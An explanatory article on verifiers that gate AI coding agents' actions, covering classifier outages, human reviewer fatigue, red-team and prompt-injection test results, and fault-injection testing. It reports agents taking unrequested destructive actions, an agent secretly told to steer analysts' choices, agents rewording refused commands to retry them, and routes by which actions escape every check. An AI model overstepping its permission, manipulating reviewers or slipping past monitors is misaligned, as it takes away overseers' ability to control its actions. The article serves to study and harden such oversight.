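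As Anthropic described it in September 2026, Claude Code chooses its classifier once per session. The first auto mode request tests whether Claude Sonnet 5 is available, and if it isn't, the session uses a backup model. If the chosen classifier goes down later in the session, Claude Code blocks actions rather than switching to a different verifier. This delays work somewhat, but the error rates don't change halfway through a task.

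If a program asks a person to approve an action and gets no answer by the deadline, it should cancel the action rather than treat silence as consent. Claude Code had a similar problem with a prompt that asks users to confirm before one of its models starts using paid credits. In sessions connected to a remote device, it used to wait 60 seconds for an answer and then continue on the user's default model. Now it can end the turn if the prompt closes unanswered, and the user can extend or remove the deadline.

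A hook may change a command after the classifier has reviewed it, for example by adding an option, so an earlier approval may not cover the command that would run. Anthropic says that under server-side review, Claude Code denies the changed command and has the agent submit it again.

Comparing the text of the command isn't always enough, because a pattern that matches branch names may match a colleague's new branch by the time the command runs. The program should record the list of branches and the latest change on each, and ask again if either is different when the command is about to run.

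Claude Code has become stricter about reusing approvals for network access. In September, it reused the classifier's approval of a particular host until new content entered the conversation. By late November, the agent had to name the hosts that each command needed, and an approval covered only that command. This requires more review but avoids relying on an outdated approval.

### When the agent runs out of attempts

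*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that also escalates to a person, but after repeated objections rather than an outage. The agents handled simulated tasks such as managing orders, email and calendars. Before each tool call, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran three simultaneous checks for invalid arguments, skipped required steps, and redundant or irrelevant calls.

If any check rejects the call, the agent gets a combined explanation and can revise its plan. After two unsuccessful retries, the gate permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the whole interaction history and all the checks' feedback. This is much more informative than the command alone, but takes much longer to read.

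Without the gate, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of 580 tasks. With the gate, it completed 30 of those 151 but failed 2 of the 429 it had previously completed. These results don't show how well people would handle the alerts.

The retries in this design let the agent respond to an objection, while the retries in the state machine above deal with a verifier that hasn't answered. A program that combines the two designs needs a separate limit for each kind of retry. Otherwise a few server timeouts could use up the agent's chances to correct a mistake.

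Running three checks at once also creates a new way to fail open. If two find no problem and the third times out, a program that blocks the call only when a check reports a problem will let it through. The program should instead hold the call unless all three checks pass.

### What should an unattended run do?

When a run is unattended, no one is there to approve or reject a held action, so the action must either expire or wait until someone returns. The program also needs a rule for whether the agent should keep working in the meantime.

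Ending the run at the first missing verdict is simple, but one garbled reply could then waste a night's work. Continuing is risky if later steps depend on the held action. For example, an agent shouldn't modify a database while its backup of that database is still waiting for a verdict. Claude Code currently compromises by having the agent work around individual failures and ending the run only if the server repeatedly fails to return a verdict.

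A sensible policy would hold the action and everything that depends on it, and let the agent keep reading, testing and making reversible edits. If the verifier stays down past a set deadline, the agent should save its work and stop. The run should then report an error and list the unchecked actions. If it reports success, the program that started it may go on to the next job as if everything had been done.

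For jobs that can wait, Claude Code has an optional setting that keeps retrying model requests. Anthropic's *错误参考*, the Chinese edition of its error reference, says that this setting retries indefinitely when the service is out of capacity. For other temporary faults, it raises the default number of retries to 300, which takes about three hours. A job that uses this setting still needs its own deadline, because a capacity shortage could otherwise keep it waiting indefinitely.

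Some unattended jobs don't need a model verifier. A nightly job that always runs the same tests can use Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, which allows actions the user has approved in advance and some that never need approval, and denies anything that would otherwise prompt the user. The session never waits for an answer, and a classifier outage doesn't stop the tests. If the agent tries to delete a remote branch and the user hasn't approved that command in advance, Claude Code denies it whether or not the classifier is working.

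## How well do people do when review passes to them?

When a verifier fails and the gate holds an action, a person often has to decide whether to approve it. Holding the command to delete remote branches does little good if that person approves it without noticing what it would delete. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it also published an experiment on how often people notice.

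### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

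The testers blocked 143 (13.6%) of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%. They caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, so the ones it missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. Requiring approval from both would have cut the number missed from 116 to 110. A team that asks a person to approve every command the verifier accepts would therefore gain very little, and would bring back all the interruptions.

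During an outage, the person replaces the verifier instead of adding to it, so the 13.6% catch rate matters more. In the earlier example, where 30% of dangerous actions arrive during outages, failing open lets through 37% of all dangerous actions and holding every action during an outage lets through 7%. If the held actions all go to people who catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, about 33% get through (7% + 0.3 × 86.4%), not much better than failing open.

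Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline could come from differences between testers, because those who click through prompts quickly may also reach 50 prompts sooner.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a decision it was announcing. The testers also had no stake in the code. Someone whose own work is at risk may check more carefully, and someone in a test environment may assume that nothing there can do real damage. Anthropic also gives no false rejection rates for these sessions, and a verifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode isn't that strict, since it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in March, but that figure comes from an earlier version and a different set of commands.

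### Would careful reviewers catch more?

People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

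One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the ones the task needed. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. Twelve of the 34 approved deleting the timesheet.

This rate isn't comparable with the testers' 13.6%. Seven of Yan's 18 prompts should have been refused, so people were often reminded to look for problems, and the session was short enough to leave little time for a habit to form. Some of the unrequested actions were also nearly harmless. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and counting that as a miss seems harsh.

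Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment, published in October 2026, in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farm advice programme. At four points they had to choose between two reasonable methods. The researchers had secretly told the agent to argue for one of the two, picked at random, without distorting the data. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if it had no influence. When the agent argued against a preference an analyst had already stated, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

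Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the 86% isn't a miss rate. But the result is a reason to be cautious about having experts review an action after they have read the agent's case for it. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, and only 15% credited the agent.

Having a stake may help only a little. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* summarises five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. The researchers gave some of them deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Answering a quiz is different from approving a deletion, but these results make it harder to blame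 the testers' poor performance entirely on their lack of a stake.

Developers who review code carefully aren't necessarily careful about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For six of the seven types of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers.

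The survey relies on developers' own reports, and its sample wasn't meant to be representative. Developers who work on critical systems may also get more requests, or have other protections that make a quick approval reasonable. None of these studies measured how well a specialist who knows the system reviews a single request when given ten minutes to investigate it. The 13.6% figure is a reasonable warning about prompts that interrupt other work, but a poor reason to drop expert review of a production database migration.

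### Signs of habitual approval

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a particular action. Anthropic suggests that many people click through the action prompts by reflex.

These approval rates are weak evidence by themselves. If nearly all requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, as OpenAI's reviewer does. Plans are not a close comparison either, since users may reject one because they want a different approach. The rise from 93% to 97% could reflect a change in what Claude asks permission for. The fall from 17% to 5% within sessions is better evidence of habit, because it concerns commands that people should have refused.

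Many people change their settings to see fewer permission prompts, or none. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that are nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found a Codex user whose rules always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with its `--yolo` flag, which turns off approvals and the sandbox.

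*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approving each one. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run, so even an attentive person can't make an informed decision from the command alone.

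People also seem to review actions least closely when they delegate the most. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and showed no sign of compensating with other safeguards. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning people about past incidents is evidently not enough to make them review closely, though the survey doesn't show that awareness makes them careless.

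### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

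Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. As a made-up example, suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the systems flag all 63. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes. Anthropic hasn't published the session counts that would rule this out.

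Users also choose their mode, which could bias the comparison. Someone working on a production system may keep manual approval because the work is risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode could look worse than it is if people use it for longer tasks with more chances to go wrong.

Under manual approval, the users' own rules also apply. A user who has allowed every Python command may never see a prompt for a harmful one, whereas auto mode sets such rules aside. We can therefore learn more from the comparison about how people actually use the two modes than about whether people or the classifier judge better.

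The grading could also favour auto mode. In March, the classifier's most common mistake was treating a vague request as consent. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will count some of the harm the classifier let through as requested by the user. Grading a sample by hand, without telling the graders which mode each session used, would help show whether this bias exists.

### The queue after a one-hour outage

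An outage can send a person far more requests than an ordinary session does. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour and, as in OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of them need review, a one-hour outage leaves 720 requests. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need six hours to review them. The hourly rate is an assumption, since the snapshot covers no stated period.

Finishing within an hour would leave that person 5 seconds per request, less than Yan's participants spent on short, plainly worded prompts. With the whole company waiting, they would be strongly tempted to approve everything that looks familiar. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that time pressure is one factor in how closely people check an agent.

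Even an unhurried reviewer would probably get tired. Suppose the reviewer performs like Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 requests and 5% in the remaining 670. If the dangerous commands are spread evenly, the reviewer catches about 6% of them overall. The other 94% run, up to six hours late. In practice the system has failed open, but those commands are logged as approved by a person, so the failure is harder to detect than if the check had been openly skipped.

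Six reviewers could clear the queue in an hour, but each would still have to review 120 requests and, at the same rates, would catch only about 10% of the dangerous ones.

Delay is also harder to justify when the reviewer is tired. If the reviewer stops only 6% of harmful actions and the chance of harm is 1%, holding an action is worthwhile only when the possible loss is at least about 1,700 times the loss from the delay, instead of 99 times.

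The real queue may be shorter, because an agent waiting for an answer stops making requests. If the 10,000 actions come from 200 agents and each agent stops at its first held action, at most 200 requests are waiting at once, or 100 minutes of work at 30 seconds each. An agent that works around held actions, as Claude Code agents now do in unattended runs, can add several requests to the queue.

People are often the bottleneck even when the verifier is working. Anthropic studied its own staff and found that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to reply. It also estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce.

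### Making the fallback workable

Most held requests don't need a person. Once the verifier is back, the program can send it the queued requests, and it will probably check all 720 much faster than people could. A person has to decide only on actions that can't wait until then. If 20 of the 720 are that urgent, a reviewer can spend three minutes on each within the hour.

The program should rank those 20 by possible harm, so that the reviewer sees the worst ones before their attention drops. While the verifier is down, the program has to use fixed rules for the ranking. Deletions without a backup might come first, then payments and messages to outsiders, and then changes that are easy to undo.

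The evidence that a shorter queue makes people more careful is mixed. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, and that they monitor automated systems less closely when busy with other tasks. Anthropic's results are consistent with this. But for a second group in Yan's experiment, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions itself and left participants the other 10, including all 7 that went beyond the task. Those participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who saw all 18. Cutting a list from 18 to 10 may make little difference when neither is long enough to tire anyone.

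What the reviewer sees probably matters as well. For the branch deletion, one screen could show:

- the user's request, "clean up old branches"
- the exact command
- every branch it would delete, with its owner and latest change
- whether anyone could restore the branches, and how long that would take
- a note that no verifier has checked the command

With this list, a reviewer can spot a colleague's active branch in seconds, while the command alone shows only a pattern. Salerno and colleagues also recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. This is consistent with the idea that showing an action's effects improves decisions, but doesn't prove it, because careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review commands closely.

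Ideally, ordinary software would collect these facts, and the reviewer would not see the agent's argument for the action, at least until after making an initial decision. Deciding first offers only partial protection, because the analysts in Anthropic's experiment often abandoned their own stated preference after the agent argued against it.

Each kind of action also needs a named reviewer and a backup. In the branch case, the reviewer should know which branches are still in use. Naming a reviewer helps mainly by getting the request to someone with the right knowledge, since the experiments with payments and penalties suggest that greater personal responsibility won't do much by itself. If anyone can clear a shared queue, the person who does is likely to be whoever most wants their own agent to continue.

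If unanswered requests expire as refusals, reviewers are under less pressure to approve everything just to empty the queue, because ignoring a request is then safe. The exception is an urgent action, such as backing up a failing disk, which needs an emergency procedure agreed in advance.

The system should also be slow to learn from these decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. A reviewer who approves ten network requests during an outage hasn't necessarily agreed to an eleventh. They also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to delete some branches can try again with a slightly different command, which adds to the queue and gives a tired reviewer another chance to approve the deletion.

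Asking people which decisions they want to make doesn't solve the problem either. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance for spending, messages, deletions and private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the system asked them about. If a team knows it would never accept an action, it is safer for the system to always refuse that action than to ask a person.

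Someone should recheck some of the reviewers' approvals afterwards. A small random sample can easily miss rare mistakes. If 1% of approvals are wrong, a sample of 50 has only about a 39% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). It makes more sense to recheck every approval that could have done serious harm, plus a random sample of the rest.

The verifier can do much of this once it is working again. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that testers had approved, or 88%. A late review can't prevent the damage, but the team may still be able to restore a deleted branch before the server discards its contents. The review needs a record of what ran and who approved it, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit their agents' actions.

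## How can a verifier and its outage path be tested?

When dangerous actions are rare, a useless verifier can score higher on accuracy than a useful one, because harmless actions contribute nearly all of the score. If 1 in 100 of an agent's actions is dangerous, a verifier that accepts everything is right 99% of the time but stops nothing. At the error rates Anthropic published in March, its fast first filter would stop 93 of every 100 dangerous actions but be right only about 91.5% of the time on the same mix. Anthropic's full two-step classifier would be right 99.4% of the time. If only 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, the full classifier would be right 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.9% for accepting everything.

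In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict whether an agent's actions would break a safety rule. Some models kept fairly high accuracy while finding few of the risky cases, especially when they had to predict several actions ahead.

Four numbers are more useful than accuracy:

- the miss rate
- the false rejection rate
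- the share of actions that reach the verifier
- the share of actions that needed a verdict and ran without one

The last two can matter more than the first. Let *c* be the share of dangerous actions that reach the verifier, *u* the share of those that run without a verdict, and *m* the miss rate. If nothing else stops them, then

share of dangerous actions that get through = (1 − *c*) + *c*·*u* + *c*·(1 − *u*)·*m*

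With invented values of 80% for *c*, 1% for *u* and 10% for *m*, about 29% of dangerous actions get through. Halving the miss rate, *m*, would lower that only to 25%. Sending 95% of dangerous actions to the verifier instead would lower it to 15%.

### Which actions reach the verifier?

The verifier's own log can't show which actions bypassed it, because an action that never reached the verifier has no entry there. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) used a second record in *guardscope* that doesn't depend on the verifier. They listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as calling a tool over the network or writing a file directly, and eight arrangements of checks that companies use in practice. Their software replayed the same 15 actions through a real agent program, with no language model involved. A sensor in the operating system's kernel, the core software that controls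 access to files and the network, recorded what happened.

Comparing the check's log with the kernel record shows whether the check evaluated each action, the action ran unchecked, or something else, such as a network block, prevented it. If the log shows a refusal, the software searches the kernel record for traces of the action and counts a failure if the action ran anyway.

A checkpoint on network tool calls evaluated only those calls. Adding the agent program's own permission system covered all seven tool calls in the test, but the other eight actions still ran unchecked every time. Those eight actions wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or read credentials without a tool call. From their analysis of the designs, Toyoda and colleagues conclude that five of the 15 routes avoid every check placed outside the kernel, so more such checks wouldn't cover them.

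A check inside the kernel could in theory cover nearly every route, but the one tested evaluated 7 of the 15 actions and none of the tool calls. It would also evaluate the branch deletion poorly, because a program at that level has access to files and connections but not to the user's request.

The runs covered only four of the 15 routes, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis alone. The runs also used two agent programs, Pi and OpenClaw, so they don't measure the coverage of Claude Code or Codex. An action counts as checked even if the check's result was wrong, so a team needs both this test and a measured miss rate.

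### How much can 52 cases settle?

The range of about 9% to 30% given earlier for Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from a standard method, the Wilson interval, which finds the true rates that fit a result reasonably well. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

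For 9 misses in 52 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate is 9.4% to 29.7%. For a false rejection rate of 0.4% on 10,000 calls, the interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%. False rejections are much easier to measure than misses because harmless actions are plentiful.

The fast filter's published miss rate of 6.6% would be 3.4 cases out of 52, which is not a whole number, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs over the same cases. Averaging removes some of the randomness in the verifier's answers but adds no new cases, so most of the uncertainty remains.

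Measuring a miss rate near 17% to within 3 percentage points takes about 600 dangerous actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, someone would have to label about 600,000 actions to find that many. Anthropic says its own set of dangerous actions is small because, for each one, Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label the attempt.

Small test sets also make it hard to tell whether a new version is better. Suppose a new verifier catches 5 of the 9 actions the old one missed, but misses one the old one caught. Misses fall from 9 to 5, but only six verdicts changed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would happen about 22% of the time.

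A test with no failures still leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. In *Parallax* (2026), a safety system for agents blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration, so its actual false rejection rate could still be as high as 6%. With a stricter setting it blocked 18 of the 50, which shows why a team should test the configuration it uses. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports no false rejections in 10,000 tries and uses the Wilson method to get an upper limit of 0.038%.

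Checking a random sample of the actions that a verifier accepted gives an upper estimate of how many accepted actions are dangerous, but it doesn't show that the verifier catches anything. If a person examines 1,000 accepted actions and finds none dangerous, then probably at most about 0.3% of accepted actions are dangerous. But if only 0.1% of all actions are dangerous, the person would also find none 37% of the time with a verifier that accepts everything.

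### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

| | Attacks that succeeded without the verifier | With the verifier |
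|---|---|---|
| Claude's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/720, or about 0.4%, for each Claude model with auto mode, if all 720 runs are independent. But the ten runs of each scenario resemble each other. If they always have the same result, the test has only 72 independent cases and the limit is 3/72, or about 4%. The correct limit is probably between the two. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, the formula that converted correlated votes into independent ones counts the 720 runs as about 131 independent runs, which gives a limit of about 2.3%.

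The zero is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 runs. A verifier that accepted everything would then have had roughly a one in seven chance of the same result. The Codex figures are better evidence of what safeguards add, since about two-thirds of the attacks that worked without them failed with Auto-review on. But the run without Auto-review used Codex's Full Access mode, so the sandbox may account for some of the difference.

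Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, without the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the underlying models rather than the full set of protections a user would have. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review a week before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure applies to an older version.

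None of these limits apply to an attacker who studies the verifier to find a weakness. The rule of three covers only attacks like those in the test, which were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models tested. Three weeks after Anthropic published its result of zero, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim to have an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time.

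### Retesting on unseen cases

When a test reveals a weakness, the developer usually fixes it and reruns the test. A pass may then show only that the verifier recognises those particular cases. A *held-out* set of cases, which the developer never sees, can show whether the fix also works on new ones.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode this way in a two-week pilot. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic a set of the successful attacks and recommendations. Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then retested the classifier on a held-out set. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

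Anthropic also reports that misses fell from 12% to 7%, but this figure covers both held-out and previously seen attacks. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the other two figures imply that the new one misses about 8% of them (the 6% still missed, plus 2% of the 88% previously caught). The fix therefore seems to have worked nearly as well on unseen attacks. However, Anthropic doesn't report the false rejection rate, and making a verifier stricter would also reduce its misses. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

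Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of whether a verifier should block a risky change when the agent first writes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early stops more harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to intervene. A tester who counts every early acceptance as a miss will get a much higher miss rate than one who counts only the last action before the damage. Before looking at any verdicts, the tester should therefore decide which action the verifier has to stop.

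A held-out set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If a team retests after every change and keeps the version that scores best, it gradually fits the verifier to the held-out cases, even if nobody has read them.

### Does a better score mean less harm?

A verifier can score well on saved cases and still help little in use, because the result also depends on how the agent responds. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a second model that predicts the consequences of each action. In one condition, consulting the predictions was optional for the agent. In another, the predictions controlled a gate, and the agent had to revise any action the gate blocked. The table compares the gate condition with a condition without predictions on simulated office tasks, with scores out of 100.

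| Agent's model | Safety, no predictions | Safety, with the gate | Completion, no predictions | Completion, with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four models, but two of them completed noticeably less work, and token use rose to 6.3 times the original. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks the agent completed safely rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini and fell for the other three models, in one case by less than one percentage point. Just offering the predictions was less effective. On the office tasks, it lowered the safety score for two models and raised it slightly for the other two.

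Zhao and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the predictions. With Qwen as the agent, reversing them raised the safety score to 90.1, higher than with the original predictions, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does little breaks few rules, so a team that looked only at the safety score would have preferred the reversed predictions. In another condition, the researchers ran each action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the actual result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the original predictions. Much of the benefit seems to come from interrupting the agent, whether or not the feedback is accurate.

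A team can run the same control on its own verifier by replacing the reasons it gives for refusals with irrelevant text. If the agent behaves just as safely, the reasons aren't improving safety, and a cheaper verifier that gives the same verdicts might work as well.

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared four conditions using 400 scenarios and four agent models. They work for the company that makes the product they tested.

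| Condition | Dangerous actions carried out | *p*-value against no check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10.6% | |
| Check the agent's text only | 8.1% | 0.060 |
| Check each action before it runs | 7.7% | 0.027 |
| Check each action and let the agent revise its plan | 7.1% | 0.007 |

The last two conditions were significantly safer than no check. But checking actions was not significantly safer than checking text (*p* = 0.744), and letting the agent revise its plan did not help significantly (*p* = 0.614). The best condition also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 2.4% of dangerous actions when the product checked only its text, and 6.8% when it checked the actions. GPT-5.2 carried out 7.2% with the text check and 5.2% with the action check.

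The paper reports 1,600 runs per condition, but its rates appear to be based on 1,000. Each model's rate is a multiple of 0.4%, which is consistent with calculating it from 250 dangerous scenarios out of the 400. The false rejection rates are consistent with the remaining 150. The comparison is therefore smaller than it looks, and its runs aren't fully independent because all four models faced the same scenarios. Verma and colleagues also report that the checks left task completion unchanged at about 71%, but a chart caption in the same paper gives 34–38%.

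A tester can measure how much the verifier contributes by keeping everything else the same. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) does this by running one agent in one environment and changing only the step that approves its commands. If an approver blocks a command, the system undoes it and gives the agent the reason. The study also includes Claude Code's auto mode, but with GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier, so that result doesn't measure the classifier Anthropic supplies.

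### Breaking the verifier on purpose

Since ordinary use rarely reveals whether a gate fails open, a team has to cause the failures itself, which engineers call *fault injection*.

The test should use an action that would do no harm if the gate let it through, such as deleting a throwaway branch on a test server. A script should send the command directly to the gate, because an agent asked to delete the branch might not issue the command, and the branch would then survive without the gate having been tested.

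Before breaking anything, the tester should confirm that the gate runs a harmless command and refuses a forbidden one. Without the harmless command, a gate that blocks everything would pass every test below. Toyoda and colleagues use a version of the forbidden-command test. Their software starts counting only after the check has refused a forbidden action and logged the refusal, because a program can be running before it is ready.

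| Fault | Expected result | Log entry that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the connection to the verifier | The gate retries, tries any backup verifier, then holds the action | "No verdict: connection failed", the number of attempts, and the final state |
| Delay the reply past the deadline | The gate holds the action and ignores an acceptance that arrives late | "No verdict: timeout", then "late reply ignored", with both times |
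| Return malformed output | The gate holds the action | "No verdict: unreadable", with the reply exactly as it arrived |
| Exceed the input limit | The gate shortens the conversation and asks again, or goes to a person | The length, the limit, and which messages the gate removed |
| Fill the human queue | Requests expire unexecuted at the deadline, and safe work continues | "Expired, never checked" for each request, with no approval recorded |

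This plan follows from the design of the gate described earlier, and a product with different rules needs different expected results.

The tester should cut the connection to the verifier and also disable the backup, since one network fault can stop both. The tester should then restore the connection and check that the gate sends the held commands to the verifier and runs each accepted command only once. If the tester changed a branch during the outage, the gate should treat a held command to delete that branch as a new action.

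A short test of the outage path can end before the retries do. Anthropic says Claude Code retries temporary failures up to 10 times, with growing gaps, before it shows an error. If the gaps began at one second and doubled each time, a tester would wait about 17 minutes for all 10 retries to finish. Tests in which the reply arrives close to the deadline need many repetitions, because the outcome may depend on a few milliseconds. By the rule of three, 300 such runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

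The tester should try several kinds of malformed output, including an empty reply, a reply cut off halfway, a reply with no verdict field, and a word that is neither "accept" nor "reject", because a gate may handle one correctly and treat another as acceptance. If several checks run at once, the tester should break one while the others accept.

The verifier's input limit can be tested with a long conversation that begins with an instruction such as "don't delete anything on the server", which may be lost when the conversation is shortened to fit. If the verifier then accepts a deletion on the server, the list of removed messages will show whether it had received the instruction.

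To test the human review queue, the tester should send more requests than the reviewers can handle before the deadline, including a few clearly dangerous ones. The dangerous commands can exist only on the screen, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, so that approving one does nothing. This test shows what share of the dangerous requests reviewers catch under pressure and whether unanswered requests expire.

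A log can be wrong about what ran, so the tester should also check the server. If the log shows that the gate held the deletion but the branch is gone, the gate failed. Over a longer period, the team can compare the server's record of deletions with the log and calculate the share with no matching acceptance from a verifier or a person, which should be zero.

The log also has to record the cause of the failure. *Auto Mode*, the documentation for another coding agent's verifier, lists a network problem, a missing model and an overlong conversation as possible causes of a single "classifier unavailable" message, so a tester who saw only that message couldn't tell which fault the gate had detected. Anthropic lists separate messages for an overlong conversation and an unavailable model. The tester should look for them in the session transcript, because Claude Code's list of recent denials omits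 some cases where the verifier returned no verdict.

### What to rerun after a change

| What changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| The verifier's model or instructions | Misses and false rejections on saved and held-out cases; shared errors; the delay, malformed output and input limit tests |
| The generator's model | Misses and false rejections on new actions from that model; shared errors; which actions reach the verifier; the input limit test |
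| The program around them | Which actions reach the verifier; every outage test |

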